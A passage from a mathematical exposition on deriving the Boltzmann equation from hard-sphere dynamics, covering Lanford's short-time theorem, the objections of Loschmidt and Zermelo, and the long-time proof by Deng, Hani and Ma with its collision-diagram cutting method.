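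The game also covers processes that run only once, because Skeptic can bet at every step without the whole process being repeated. Cournot's principle, in a new form, again links the mathematics to experience. At fair odds, no strategy turns one unit into a million with a probability of more than one in a million, so if Skeptic makes that much, there is reason to reject the odds. The odds have to come from outside the game, for instance from a physical theory, and how large a gain should discredit them remains a matter of judgement.

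## From colliding particles to the Boltzmann equation over short times

The first step from atoms to continua is to derive the Boltzmann equation of 1872, which governs the velocity distribution of a gas, from Newton's laws for single particles. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved this step is valid, but only for a time so short that most of the particles have not yet collided. His theorem also explains how time-reversible laws of motion can lead to an irreversible equation.

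### Balls that bounce

Lanford modelled a gas as a *hard-sphere system*, which consists of N identical balls of diameter ε that move in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy. Suppose that two balls with velocities v and w touch, and let ω be the arrow of length 1 that points from the centre of the first towards the centre of the second. The number a = (v − w)·ω is the speed at which the balls approach each other along the line between their centres. The collision changes their velocities to

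v′ = v − aω and w′ = w + aω.

The balls swap the parts of their velocities that lie along the line of centres and keep the rest. For example, a ball that hits a resting ball head-on stops, and the other moves off at the first ball's speed. Total momentum and energy stay the same. Applying the rule twice gives back the original velocities v and w, so reversing all the velocities at some moment would make the balls retrace their paths.

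The positions and velocities at one moment determine all later ones, apart from exceptional cases of probability zero, such as three balls colliding at once. But the motion is very sensitive to small changes. *From Newton to Boltzmann* (Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Texier, 2012) points out that moving one ball by a distance of about ε can turn a collision into a miss.

Lanford therefore treated the initial state as random. Let f₀(x, v) be a probability density for the position x and velocity v of one ball. One draws all N balls independently from f₀ and rejects any draw in which two balls overlap. The density of a complete initial state is then proportional to

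f₀(x₁, v₁) × f₀(x₂, v₂) × … × f₀(x_N, v_N)

if no balls overlap, and zero otherwise. This choice is a physical assumption, and nothing random happens after the start. The *one-particle density* f₁(t, x, v) is the probability density for finding a given ball at x with velocity v at time t. Many recent proofs also make the number of balls random because, as Golse (2023), in *Validité de la théorie cinétique des gaz*, explains, fixing it creates a slight dependence between the balls that has no physical origin.

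### How many balls, and how small

For a limit with infinitely many balls, one has to decide how fast they shrink. Harold Grad worked out the answer in 1949. Two balls touch when their centres are ε apart, so a moving ball hits any other ball whose centre comes within ε of its path. In three dimensions it sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of πε². If the gas fills a box of volume 1, a path of length 1 leads to roughly πNε² collisions. In d dimensions the number is proportional to

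α = Nε^(d−1),

which is the *collision rate*. In the *Boltzmann–Grad limit*, N grows and ε shrinks while α stays fixed. In three dimensions, halving the diameter requires four times as many balls. If N grew more slowly than this, collisions would disappear in the limit, and if it grew faster, they would become infinitely frequent.

The balls fill a volume proportional to Nε³ = αε, which tends to zero. With α = 1, a million balls have a diameter of 0.001 and fill about 0.05 per cent of the box, while a hundred million have a diameter of 0.0001 and fill about 0.005 per cent. The limit therefore describes a thin gas, in which three balls almost never collide at once.

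### The Boltzmann equation

Write f(v) for the density of particles with velocity v at a given place and time. The Boltzmann equation for hard spheres is

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = α ∫∫ [f(v′) f(w′) − f(v) f(w)] ((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dw.

The left side describes free motion. The term ∂f/∂t is the rate of change at a fixed place, and v·∇f accounts for particles that drift in and out at velocity v. Without collisions, the right side would be zero and the density would travel along straight lines.

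The right side counts collisions. The product f(v) f(w) gives the loss, because a particle with velocity v changes velocity when it hits one with velocity w. The product f(v′) f(w′) gives the gain from collisions that produce a particle with velocity v. Applying the collision rule twice restores the original velocities, so a collision also turns v′ and w′ into v and w. The factor ((v − w)·ω)₊ is the speed of approach, or zero if the particles are moving apart. It appears because particles that approach faster collide more often. The integrals sum over all velocities w of the partner and all directions ω.

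Gain and loss balance exactly if f is a *Maxwellian*, the bell-shaped distribution of velocities in a gas at equilibrium. For a Maxwellian, f(v) f(w) depends only on the total momentum and energy of the two particles, which a collision does not change.

Boltzmann showed that every other distribution moves in one direction. He considered the quantity

H = ∫∫ f log f dx dv,

which is the entropy with its sign reversed. Write p for f(v′) f(w′) and q for f(v) f(w). Using the symmetry between the two particles, and between a collision and its reverse, one finds that H changes at a rate of −α/4 times an integral of (p − q) log(p/q), weighted by the speed of approach. The factors p − q and log(p/q) always have the same sign, so H can never increase. This is Boltzmann's *H-theorem*. It gives the equation a direction in time that the motion of the balls does not have.

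### Where molecular chaos enters

The balls themselves obey a similar equation, but with pairs in place of products. Let f₂ be the joint density of two balls. In the limit of many balls, f₁ changes through free motion and through

α ∫∫ [f₂(x, v′; x − εω, w′) − f₂(x, v; x + εω, w)] ((v − w)·ω)₊ dω dw.

Solving this equation for f₁ requires knowing f₂. The equation for f₂ contains the density f₃ of triples, because either ball of the pair may hit a third, and the chain of equations continues in this way up to the density of all N balls. Physicists call it the *BBGKY hierarchy*, after Bogoliubov, Born, Green, Kirkwood and Yvon. The whole chain is as hard to solve as the original equations of motion.

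Boltzmann truncated it by assuming *molecular chaos*, which means that two particles about to collide are statistically independent. Then f₂ is the product of two one-particle densities, and the expression above becomes the right side of the Boltzmann equation when ε is negligible.

The independence assumption must not extend to pairs that have just collided, since the collision has made their velocities depend on each other. In the gain term, one first uses the collision rule to express the pair after the collision in terms of the pair before it, and only then assumes independence. Golse shows that if one skips this step and treats all touching pairs as independent, the collision term becomes an integral of f(v) f(w) (v − w)·ω over all directions ω. Opposite directions cancel, so the integral is zero and the gas would behave as if its particles never collided. The direction of time in the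 Boltzmann equation thus comes from treating the moments before and after a collision differently.

### Lanford's theorem

Lanford assumed independence only at time zero, and proved that enough of it survives to give the Boltzmann equation over a short time. Suppose that f₀ is continuous and never exceeds C exp(−β|v|²/2) for some positive constants C and β, so that very fast balls are very rare. Then, for a fixed collision rate, there is a time T > 0, depending only on C and β, such that for all times t up to T, f₁(t, x, v) converges in the Boltzmann–Grad limit to the solution of the Boltzmann equation that starts from f₀. Over the same period, the joint density of any fixed number of balls converges to the product of their separate densities at almost all positions and velocities.

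The result about pairs implies that the theorem describes the vast majority of initial states and not just an average over them, as *Probability as typicality* stresses. Consider the share of balls that lie in some region with velocities in some range. The mean squared difference between this share and its expected value is the sum of a term of order 1/N and a term that measures the dependence between pairs, and both tend to zero. The bound that proves the law of large numbers for coin tosses then shows that, with a probability that tends to 1, the share is close to the value from the Boltzmann equation.

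To calculate f₁ at time t, Lanford followed one ball backwards in time. If the ball has moved freely since time zero, f₀ gives the contribution. It may instead have hit a second ball at some time t₁, and then he had to follow both further back. One of the two may have hit a third ball at an earlier time t₂, and so on. A *collision history* records which ball joins which, and at what time, angle and velocity. The density f₁ is the sum over all histories with any number of collisions, including none, each weighted by the initial density of the balls involved. Gains count as positive and losses as negative. The histories are a tool for calculation and are generally not the paths of actual balls.

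The Boltzmann equation has an expansion of the same form, with points instead of balls. The proof then shows in two steps that the two sums agree in the limit.

One step bounds the sums. The first ball to join can only attach to the original one, the second can attach to either of two, and the s-th to any of s, which makes 1 × 2 × … × s = s! arrangements. However, the collision times have to be in order, and the set of ordered times between 0 and t has volume tˢ/s!. The factorials cancel. Leaving aside a complication with fast balls, the histories with s collisions contribute at most a constant times

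(Kαt)ˢ,

where K depends on C and β. If Kαt is less than 1, these bounds have a finite sum, and long histories contribute very little.

The other step compares the histories one by one. Between the moments when new balls join, the balls already in a history can also hit each other, which is called a *recollision*. For example, ball A hits ball B, which then bounces off ball C and hits A again. Recollisions are a problem for the proof because A and B have already collided, so they are not independent when they meet again. Recollisions also have no counterpart in the Boltzmann expansion, where the particles are points and miss each other.

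Recollisions are rare. To hit A again, B has to leave C in almost exactly the right direction, because A is only about ε wide. If A is far away compared with its size, the fraction of directions that lead to a hit is roughly ε² in three dimensions, which tends to zero. In a history without recollisions, the balls differ from the points of the Boltzmann expansion only in position, by about ε per collision, and this difference also vanishes in the limit.

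### Why the proof stops so early

The restriction to short times comes entirely from bounding the series, and *A brief introduction to the scaling limits and effective equations* (2020) calls it "purely technical". Golse puts the time Lanford reached at one fifth of the *mean free time*, the average time between two collisions of the same particle. If collisions happen at a steady rate, only about 18 per cent of the particles have collided by then. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) puts the mean free time at about a billionth of a second for a gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure.

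The bound is so weak because it adds up the sizes of all contributions, even though gains and losses largely cancel. Bodineau and colleagues compare this, with some exaggeration, to solving the equation dy/dt = y². If y starts at y₀, the solution is y₀/(1 − y₀t), which becomes infinite at time 1/y₀. In a real gas the losses counteract such growth, but the proof does not use them.

However, the gas itself seems to become harder to analyse at about this time. If one links all balls that have collided with each other, directly or through others, the linked groups stay small at first. Numerical and formal arguments that Bodineau and colleagues cite suggest that the groups grow explosively after about one mean free time, much as a giant connected group suddenly appears in a random network as links are added. The Boltzmann equation may still hold after that, but a proof that follows whole groups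 of balls has to deal with enormous ones.

Stopping just before time T and applying the theorem again from there does not extend the result past T. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2016), in *One-sided convergence in the Boltzmann-Grad limit*, show that the argument can be restarted if one keeps track of exactly where the densities converge. But the bound on fast balls gets worse as the proof moves forward, so each restart begins with worse constants and covers less time, and the total never exceeds the original T.

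Golse notes that engineers who specialize in thin gases use the Boltzmann equation in simulations that cover far longer times than Lanford's proof does.

### The objections of Loschmidt and Zermelo

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that Boltzmann could not have derived his H-theorem from mechanics alone. If a gas evolves so that H falls, and every velocity is then reversed, the particles retrace their paths and H rises again. Loschmidt's example was a gas in which a single particle has all the energy and the rest are still. Collisions spread the energy among the particles. Newton's laws equally allow the reversed motion, which would return all the energy to one particle. Boltzmann replied that the velocities required for this are extremely improbable.

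Ernst Zermelo's objection of 1896 relied on Henri Poincaré's theorem that an isolated mechanical system in a closed container will, from almost any initial state, eventually return arbitrarily close to that state. A quantity that depends on the state of the gas therefore cannot keep falling forever.

According to *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics* (2008), Loschmidt's argument shows that H increases from some states and that Boltzmann's use of his theorem was therefore seriously incomplete. Any proof has to specify which states it excludes.

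Lanford's theorem does this using probability. It allows initial states from which H rises, but their total probability tends to zero in the limit. Loschmidt could still take a typical gas at some time before T, reverse its velocities, and ask why the theorem does not apply to the result. The one-particle density of the reversed gas looks unremarkable, and even pairs of its particles are independent at almost all positions and velocities.

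Bodineau and colleagues answered this in their 2016 paper by examining the exceptions. After some time, the remaining dependence is concentrated in pairs of particles that have recently collided. These are a tiny share of all pairs and are moving apart, so they do not affect what happens next. Reversing the velocities makes exactly these pairs approach each other, so molecular chaos fails for pairs about to collide, which is where the Boltzmann equation requires it. The reversed gas therefore does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions and can retrace its path without contradicting the theorem.

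They also constructed an example that shows how much depends on such small sets. They took the usual random initial state and removed every configuration in which any two balls would collide within a short time δ. Pairs in this new state are still independent except on a vanishingly small set, but the balls move freely until δ has passed, so the Boltzmann equation is wrong during that time. Independence in the ordinary, approximate sense is therefore not enough to derive the equation.

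Zermelo's objection has a different answer, which concerns the order of the limits. The theorem first fixes a period of time and then lets the number of balls grow. In a large gas, the returns that Poincaré predicted take far longer than any such period. For instance, a thin gas of only 100 balls at equilibrium has all of them in the left half of its box for about one part in 10³⁰ of the time. But Lanford's theorem tests this answer very little, because it covers such a short period. The period is long enough for H to decrease, as *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation* (2016) points out, but not for the gas to settle towards equilibrium.

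The theorem also does not derive a direction of time from Newton's laws. If the balls are independent at time zero, the same proof applied backwards in time gives the Boltzmann equation with the sign of its collision term reversed, and entropy is higher both before and after time zero. The asymmetry comes from choosing an initial moment at which the balls are independent. The theorem shows that irreversible behaviour follows from such a start, but it does not explain why real gases would have started that way.

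### What others added before 2024

For nearly fifty years, mathematicians could extend Lanford's result to long times only in special situations.

By 1989 Reinhard Illner and Mario Pulvirenti had derived the Boltzmann equation for all times for a gas close to vacuum. Their gas is very thin and spreads into infinite space, so its particles soon move apart and stop colliding. The expansion over collision histories converges at all times because there are so few collisions. In 2016 this was still the only case in which anyone had derived the full equation for all times.

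Gallagher and colleagues filled a gap in Lanford's theorem itself. Experts considered the case of hard spheres completely solved, but the three mathematicians could not find a written proof that recollisions are negligible. For points, the velocities that lead to a recollision have probability zero, which is easy to show. For balls of a fixed size their probability is small but positive, and one has to bound it. The bound must also survive the small shifts in position that build up as more balls join a history. Gallagher and colleagues described the dangerous velocities geometrically and proved both points, which gave an explicit rate of convergence. (Bodineau and colleagues later corrected one of the estimates by a logarithmic factor, which did not affect the conclusion.)

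They also completed a proof that Francis King had begun in his 1975 thesis, for particles that repel each other smoothly over a short distance instead of bouncing instantly. A collision then takes time and a third particle can interfere, so the proof has to show that this is rare. Their results still hold only for a fraction of the mean free time. *Book review* (2015), an assessment of their monograph, calls this an unavoidable feature of the expansion. That agrees with the view that the restriction is technical, meaning that it comes from the method and a longer derivation would need a different one.

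Others extended the derivation to longer times for a gas close to equilibrium. At equilibrium the probability distribution of all the balls does not change, so it gives bounds that do not worsen over time. In the simplest case, only one ball starts out of equilibrium. Its density then follows a linear version of the Boltzmann equation, because it collides with balls whose distribution is already known. Disturbing all the balls slightly and in the same way gives the *linearized* equation, which describes small deviations from a Maxwellian.

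Thierry Bodineau, Isabelle Gallagher and Laure Saint-Raymond used these bounds to go beyond the mean free time. They divided the time into short steps and discarded histories in which the number of collisions grew too quickly from one step to the next, after proving that such histories contribute little. One of their results near equilibrium holds for a time that grows like log log log N. This tends to infinity, but so slowly that the triple logarithm is only about 1.4 for N = 10²⁴. With Sergio Simonella, they later described the random fluctuations of a gas around equilibrium over long times. *The propagation of chaos for a rarefied gas of hard spheres* (2016) calls the settings in which anyone had overcome the short time limit "very restrictive". None of them covered a gas that is both far from equilibrium and dense enough to go on colliding.

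### Why a fluid needs longer times

Hilbert's programme needs such a gas because the next step, from the Boltzmann equation to the equations of fluids, lets the collision rate α grow without bound. Particles then collide so often that the gas behaves as a continuous fluid. The mean free time is proportional to 1/α, so the period that Lanford's theorem covers shrinks to zero, while a sound wave takes the same time to cross the box. If that time contains 1,000 mean free times, the theorem covers only the first 1/5,000 of it.

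One can also choose units in which the collision rate stays at 1. The solution of the Boltzmann equation must then remain valid for a time that grows at least in proportion to α, as Deng, Hani and Ma explain in their 2025 paper on the fluid equations. A fixed multiple of Lanford's time would not be enough, because as α grows, each particle undergoes ever more collisions before the fluid has moved noticeably. Deriving the fluid equations this way therefore requires controlling recollisions over arbitrarily many mean free times, which Deng, Hani and Ma first achieved in 2024.

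## The long-time derivation by Deng, Hani and Ma

In August 2024, nearly fifty years after Lanford's theorem, Deng, Hani and Ma removed its limit on time. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* proved that a gas of hard spheres in unbounded space follows the Boltzmann equation for as long as the equation has a well-behaved solution. In March 2025 they extended the result to a periodic box, where a sphere that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. The 2024 proof is about 190 pages long, and most of it deals with spheres that meet again after they have already influenced each other.

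### What the theorems state

Both theorems start from the same kind of random state as Lanford's, with initial density f₀ and a random number of balls. The main assumption concerns the Boltzmann equation and not the balls. The solution f that starts from f₀ has to exist up to some time T and satisfy

f(t, x, v) ≤ A exp(−2β|v|²)

for some positive constants A and β at all times t up to T. In other words, the gas never piles up without limit at any point, and very fast particles stay rare. The initial density must also change gradually from place to place.

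Theorem 1 of their 2025 paper on the fluid equations covers a box in two or three dimensions. It allows the collision rate α, the bound A and the time T to grow as the balls shrink, provided that

max(1, α) × max(1, A) × max(1, T) ≪ (log |log ε|)^(1/2),

where ≪ means that the left side is at most a small constant times the right. Then, if ε is small enough, every time t up to T and every group of s ≤ |log ε| balls satisfy

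∫ |f_s(t, z₁, …, z_s) − f(t, z₁) × … × f(t, z_s)| dz₁ … dz_s ≤ ε^θ.

Here zᵢ is the position and velocity of ball i, f_s is the joint density of s balls, and the integral leaves out positions at which balls overlap. The exponent θ is positive and depends only on the dimension. For s = 1, the formula bounds the total difference between the true density of the balls and the density that the Boltzmann equation gives. For larger s, it shows that s balls are nearly independent.

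For fixed α, A and T, the condition holds once ε is small enough, because the right side grows without limit. But it grows extremely slowly, from about 1.8 at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ to 10 only when ε has about 10⁴³ zeros after the decimal point. The error bound is also weak in practice. In the 2024 proof, θ is 1/354,294 in three dimensions, so ε^θ falls to one half only when ε is below 10^(−100,000). Deng, Hani and Ma chose this value for convenience, and expect the true exponent for a single ball to be close to 1. The theorems prove what happens in the limit, but they give no usable error estimate for a gas in a laboratory.

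The theorems also assume that the solution f exists. For general initial states, mathematicians can prove this only for short times. Ronald DiPerna and Pierre-Louis Lions constructed solutions for all times in 1989, but these are so weak that nobody knows whether they are unique, and the theorems do not apply to them. If the solution breaks down at some moment, the theorems cover every period that ends before then. They thus reduce a question about an enormous number of balls to a still difficult question about a single equation.

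If a gas in a box starts close enough to a Maxwellian, the solution is known to exist for all times. The theorem then covers any fixed period, including one long enough for the gas to settle towards equilibrium.

### Short layers of time

Lanford's sum over collision histories stops converging after a fraction of the mean free time. Deng, Hani and Ma therefore divide the period from 0 to T into many short layers of length τ and use a separate sum in each.

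Earlier attempts to restart Lanford's argument failed because the bound on fast balls got worse at each restart. Deng, Hani and Ma assume that f obeys the same bound at all times. Since the true density is close to f at the start of each layer, the sum for that layer begins with almost the same constants as the sum for the previous one. Each layer still weakens the decay at high velocities a little, but they spread this loss so that the total is at most a tenth, however many layers there are.

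Like Lanford's proof, the new one does not analyse how gains and losses cancel. Bodineau and colleagues, whose own earlier results had been among the best for long times, explain in their 2026 exposition that it assumes the result of this cancellation, a solution that stays bounded.

However, the balls are no longer independent when the next layer starts at time τ, because earlier collisions have correlated some of them.

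### Why small correlations are not enough

For two balls, the correlation is E₂ = f₂ − f₁f₁, which is zero if they are independent. For three balls one writes

f₃ = f₁f₁f₁ + (three terms of the form f₁E₂) + E₃,

where each of the three terms treats one ball as independent and the other two as correlated. Larger groups work in the same way. For a group H of correlated balls, Deng, Hani and Ma want to show that the total size of E_H is at most ε^(c|H|), where |H| is the number of balls in the group and c is some positive constant.

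The obvious plan is to show that if correlations are small at the end of one layer, they are also small at the end of the next. Mario Pulvirenti and Sergio Simonella came close to this in 2017. Their result implies that if correlations are small at every position and velocity, they are small in total a short time later. But correlations that are small in total may still be large on a tiny set, so the result cannot be applied a second time.

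Deng, Hani and Ma give a reason why no argument of this type can succeed. Suppose that small correlations at time τ were enough to guarantee that the gas follows the Boltzmann equation until 2τ. Now reverse all the velocities at time τ. The reversed correlations are just as small by any ordinary measure, so the reversed gas would also have to follow the Boltzmann equation, and its H would continue to fall. But the reversed gas retraces its path to the initial state, where H was higher. Loschmidt's objection therefore also restricts proofs, since any successful one has to use some information that distinguishes the gas from its reversal.

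Deng, Hani and Ma keep track of how each correlation arose. Some of the balls in a history are independent at the start of a layer, and for these the proof uses their density, which is close to f, instead of tracing them further back. It traces only the correlated balls into the previous layer, where some of the balls they met are again independent and others correlated, and so on back to time zero. Tracing only the correlated balls keeps the sum under control because each correlation contributes a small power of ε, which outweighs the growing number of histories. If the proof traced every ball to time zero, it would run into Lanford's divergent sum again. According to Bodineau and colleagues, others had separated the independent part of a hard-sphere gas before, but nobody had used the solution of the Boltzmann equation to control it.

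### Collision histories as diagrams

Each correlation is now a sum over collision histories that may extend through many layers. Deng, Hani and Ma represent each history by a diagram they call a *molecule*, which is unrelated to the molecules of the gas. Each collision is a node, and each stretch of free motion between two collisions is a line. Time runs upwards, so two lines enter each node from below and two leave it at the top. The diagram shows which balls collide, in what order and in which layer, but leaves out the exact positions, velocities and times.

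(There is another kind of node for two balls whose paths cross without any effect. It appears because one has to express the condition that two groups of balls never meet, and the convenient way to do so is to take all cases and subtract those in which they do meet.)

What matters most in a diagram is its number of independent loops,

ρ = (lines that join two nodes) − (nodes) + (connected pieces).

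A tree has none. A loop means that two balls meet whose pasts are already linked, which is a recollision in the broad sense.

Tracing correlations backwards usually produces loops. A ball correlated at the boundary between two layers is linked to other such balls by collisions below the boundary. These balls are usually also linked above it, which is why they are being traced. The paths above and below the boundary together form a loop.

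The proof then weighs the number of diagrams against their probability. There are at most Cᵐmᵖ diagrams with m nodes and p = ρ loops, for some constant C, because there are at most about Cᵐ trees and each loop adds one more line. If m is at most a power of |log ε|, each loop therefore multiplies the number of diagrams by no more than a power of |log ε|. Suppose one can also show that each loop reduces the probability by a factor ε^γ, with γ > 0, and that each node contributes a factor of about τ. All diagrams with m nodes and ρ loops together then contribute at most roughly

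(Cτ)ᵐ × (|log ε|ᴷ ε^γ)^ρ,

where K is another constant. The first factor is small because the layers are short. The second tends to zero with ε, since a power of ε shrinks faster than any power of the logarithm grows. So histories with many recollisions are numerous, but they are so improbable that they contribute very little.

To keep the diagrams small enough for this count, Deng, Hani and Ma let two balls pass through each other if their collision would create a linked group with more than a power of |log ε| balls in one layer, or with more than a fixed number Γ of recollisions. They then have to prove that this change to the motion almost never makes a difference.

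### Three balls and one recollision

The factor ε^γ is central to the proof, and a small case shows where it comes from. In three dimensions, suppose ball A hits ball B, B hits ball C, and B then bounces back and hits A again. The diagram has three nodes: AB, BC and AB again. The path of A joins the two AB nodes, and the path of B joins each of them to BC. With three lines, three nodes and one connected piece, ρ = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

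To estimate the probability, treat the final collision as given, with its time, place and velocities, and look backwards from it. Let u be the relative speed of A and B just before they met, and let s be the time since B hit C. When B hit C, A and B were about us apart. B's velocity before it hit C could have been almost anything, depending on how C was moving and on the angle of impact. But B had to be coming from A, which is a target of width about ε at a distance us. Roughly a fraction (ε/us)² of all directions meets this requirement, or all of them if the balls are nearly touching. Adding up over all s within the layer gives

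∫₀^τ min(1, (ε/us)²) ds ≤ 2ε/u.

Without the earlier collision between A and B, B could have come from anywhere, and the integral would be τ. The loop therefore multiplies the integral by about ε.

Two given balls collide within a layer with probability of order ε², and a single collision creates a correlation of the same order. The extra collision with C does not reduce the order of magnitude, because about 1/ε² other balls could take the place of C. The history with the recollision therefore contributes about ε³ to the correlation of A and B.

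Most of the integral comes from very small s, of order ε/u, when all three balls are almost in contact. If at least a fixed time s₀ must pass between the last two collisions, the integral is at most ε²/(u²s₀), and the loop contributes a factor of ε² instead of ε, a difference that matters in the box.

For their general argument, Deng, Hani and Ma need only some positive power of ε. In three dimensions they settle for γ = 1/81.

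### Cutting a larger diagram

For a diagram with hundreds of loops, the probability is an integral over the positions and velocities on all the lines and the times of all the collisions. The result of the estimate depends on the order in which one integrates. The *cutting algorithm* finds a good order. To cut a diagram in two is to treat everything in one part as known while integrating over the other part. Repeated cuts leave pieces with one or two nodes, which one can calculate directly. The names of the pieces give the number of unknown lines at each node:

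| Piece | What it consists of | Factor in d dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| {4} | one collision, no line known | ε^(−(d−1)) |
| {3} | one collision, one line known | a constant |
| {2} | one collision, two lines known | a constant |
| {33} | two linked collisions, one line known at each | ε^γ |

The example with three balls splits into a {4}, the final collision, and a {33}, the two earlier ones. A {4} is harmful because it makes no use of the fact that two particular balls had to meet. In general, a diagram that links a group H of balls contributes at most

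ε^(γ × good + (d−1) × (|H| − bad)),

where "good" is the number of {33} pieces and "bad" is the number of {4} pieces. The algorithm has to produce many good pieces, in proportion to ρ, without producing too many bad ones.

Bodineau and colleagues show why the order matters with a ladder whose upper side lies in one layer and whose lower side lies in the next layer down. With ten rungs, it has 20 nodes, 28 lines and therefore nine loops. If one first removes the two nodes of the rung at one end, each node of the next rung has one known line, and the rung joins the two nodes, so together they form a {33}. Removing this rung puts the following one in the same position, so the nine loops yield nine good pieces. If one removes the whole upper side first, the first two nodes of the lower side still form a {33}, but each later node has one known line from above and another from its neighbour, which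 makes it a {2}. The same nine loops then yield only one good piece.

Most diagrams are much less regular than a ladder. Deng, Hani and Ma first select two sets of layers where the number of lines between them is at least a fixed fraction of ρ, and discard the rest of the diagram in a controlled way. The remaining diagram is roughly an upper and a lower tree with many links between them. The best order of cutting depends on where the links are. If many upper nodes have two links to the lower tree, cutting the lower tree first makes these nodes part of good pieces. If the upper nodes have one link each and lie together in a few clusters, they alternate between the trees as in the ladder. If the nodes are scattered in many separate clusters, they remove the lower tree first and find the good pieces in the gaps between clusters.

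A {33} also sometimes fails to gain anything, for instance when three balls start very close together. But such closeness is improbable, and when it happens often in a diagram, cutting in a different order makes use of that improbability.

No order works when three balls collide with each other repeatedly within a layer. The first loop gives a good piece, but after that the motion is fully determined, so only {2} pieces are left. The altered motion therefore allows at most Γ recollisions in a group, so a single factor ε^γ, shared among at most Γ loops, still gives ε^(γ/Γ) for each.

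It remains to show that groups with more than Γ recollisions are rare. The 2024 proof relies on a theorem that Dmitri Burago, Serge Ferleger and Alexey Kononenko published in 1998, which limits the total number of collisions that q hard balls can have in unbounded space. The limit depends only on q and the dimension. It is of order q to the power q², which is very crude but sufficient. A group with more recollisions than this limit must contain more than q balls, and the additional balls supply additional good pieces.

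With the correlations under control, the rest of the proof compares the gas with the Boltzmann equation within each layer, much as Lanford did.

### What the box adds

The 2024 theorem is not quite enough to derive the equations of fluids. In unbounded space, it requires the gas to thin out far away, so that its total mass is finite. Bodineau and colleagues point out that this excludes a gas that fills all of space and is close to equilibrium, which is the usual starting point for those equations. They also note that the theorem does not state explicitly how fast the time T may grow. The 2025 theorem addresses the first problem by putting the gas in a periodic box and the second through its condition on α, A and T.

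In a periodic box, two balls can collide twice in a row, without hitting a third in between, by travelling around the box and meeting again. The velocity of one relative to the other must then point almost exactly at a periodic copy of the other ball. The copies are at least about one box length away and only about ε wide, so the fraction of suitable directions is of order ε^(d−1). Only a few copies can be reached before time T, so these double collisions require little extra work.

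A greater difficulty is that balls in a box never separate permanently. Even two balls can go round the box and collide any number of times, so the bound of Burago, Ferleger and Kononenko fails. The argument that groups with too many recollisions are rare relies on this bound, so it fails too.

Deng, Hani and Ma recover part of the bound. Over a short enough time, a few balls that stay close together move as they would in unbounded space, so the bound still applies to them. If the balls collide more often than the bound permits, a considerable time must pass between some two successive collisions. Deng, Hani and Ma call the corresponding line in the diagram a *long bond*. As in the calculation for three balls, such a gap makes a recollision much less likely, so in three dimensions a {33} with a long bond gains almost ε² instead of about ε.

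This is almost enough. At a fixed collision rate, there are about 1/ε² balls with which a troublesome group could start, so the estimate has to gain slightly more than ε² for such groups to disappear from the whole gas. The new algorithm therefore looks for a {33} with a long bond and one further source of gain. If there is none, it finds two ordinary {33}s, which together gain almost ε², and again adds a further gain. In four dimensions the gain would have to exceed ε³, which this algorithm does not achieve. Deng, Hani and Ma believe that the theorem holds there too, but they have proved it only in two and three dimensions.

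### From waves to particles

The plan of the proof comes from a different subject. In *wave turbulence*, physicists describe a large number of weakly interacting waves by an equation for their average intensity. Rudolf Peierls wrote down the first equation of this kind in 1929, for vibrations in crystals, and Klaus Hasselmann's work of the 1960s on ocean waves led to modern forecasts of the sea surface. In one standard case, the equation has the same form as Boltzmann's, except that the collision term contains

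f(v′)f(w′)[f(v) + f(w)] − f(v)f(w)[f(v′) + f(w′)]

in place of f(v′)f(w′) − f(v)f(w).

The underlying waves obey a version of the Schrödinger equation in which they influence each other. Like Newton's laws, this equation is reversible in time, while the equation for the average intensity is not. Deng and Hani first derived the irreversible equation for short times, as Lanford had done for particles, and in 2023 extended the derivation to as long as the solution exists. In that proof they already divided time into layers, traced only the correlations back to the start, and counted loops in diagrams made of "atoms". The {33} pattern was the basic source of gain there too.

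But the two proofs differ in many details. The waves are in a box whose size tends to infinity, which raises difficult questions in number theory that do not arise for particles. The sum over diagrams for waves also converges only because arbitrarily large diagrams cancel each other. The proof for particles does not need cancellation on that scale, but Deng, Hani and Ma had to account for groups that do not meet, and their cutting algorithm is more complicated. They suggest that this is because collisions of hard spheres are so abrupt.

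### Particles that repel at a short distance

Real molecules begin to repel each other before they touch, unlike hard spheres. Deng, Hani and Ma predicted in 2024 that their method would extend to such forces, as long as the forces vanish beyond a distance of order ε. Deng, Jiang and Wu proved this in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (November 2026) for a class of purely repulsive forces in unbounded space. The repulsion has to become infinitely strong as the distance between two particles goes to zero, and its shape has to satisfy some technical conditions. The conclusion is the same as for hard spheres in any dimension from two upwards, with an error of at most ε^θ, except that the collision term of the Boltzmann equation now depends on the force.

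Unlike for hard spheres, there is no known limit on how often a few of these particles can collide, even within a short time and in unbounded space. Deng, Jiang and Wu therefore collect an excessive run of collisions among a few particles into a single object, a *box* (unrelated to the periodic box). They record only the beginning and end of the run, each of which already contains a loop and so provides a gain. The collisions in between no longer add to the number of diagrams. A third particle can also arrive while two others are still interacting, which does not happen with hard spheres. This makes the diagrams more complicated, but such encounters are rare enough to provide a gain.

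OpenAI had released a proof of a related result on 6 October 2026, shortly before they finished. It covers three dimensions and allows forces that attract at some distances, as those between real molecules do. It shows that any fixed number of particles become independent in the limit, but gives no rate of convergence. The proof also works in layers of time. It sums over whole groups of interacting particles on a fine grid of times, and bounds them using the energy, in place of molecule diagrams and a cutting algorithm. The layered strategy can therefore be carried out without the diagrams.

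In February 2026, Bodineau and colleagues described the problem as fully open for forces that weaken with distance but never vanish. They consider these forces more relevant to physics. With such forces, distant particles constantly deflect every particle slightly, and the gain and loss terms in the Boltzmann equation are both infinite. Only their difference is well defined, so a proof would have to use the cancellation between them from the start.

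## From the Boltzmann equation to the equations of fluids

To derive the equations of fluids from the Boltzmann equation, mathematicians let the collision rate α grow without bound. They understood this step, the *hydrodynamic limit*, long before they could derive the Boltzmann equation itself for long times. In their 2025 paper, Deng, Hani and Ma relied almost entirely on existing theorems for the hydrodynamic limit, and combined them with their own long-time derivation to obtain the fluid equations in a few pages.

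### Local Maxwellians

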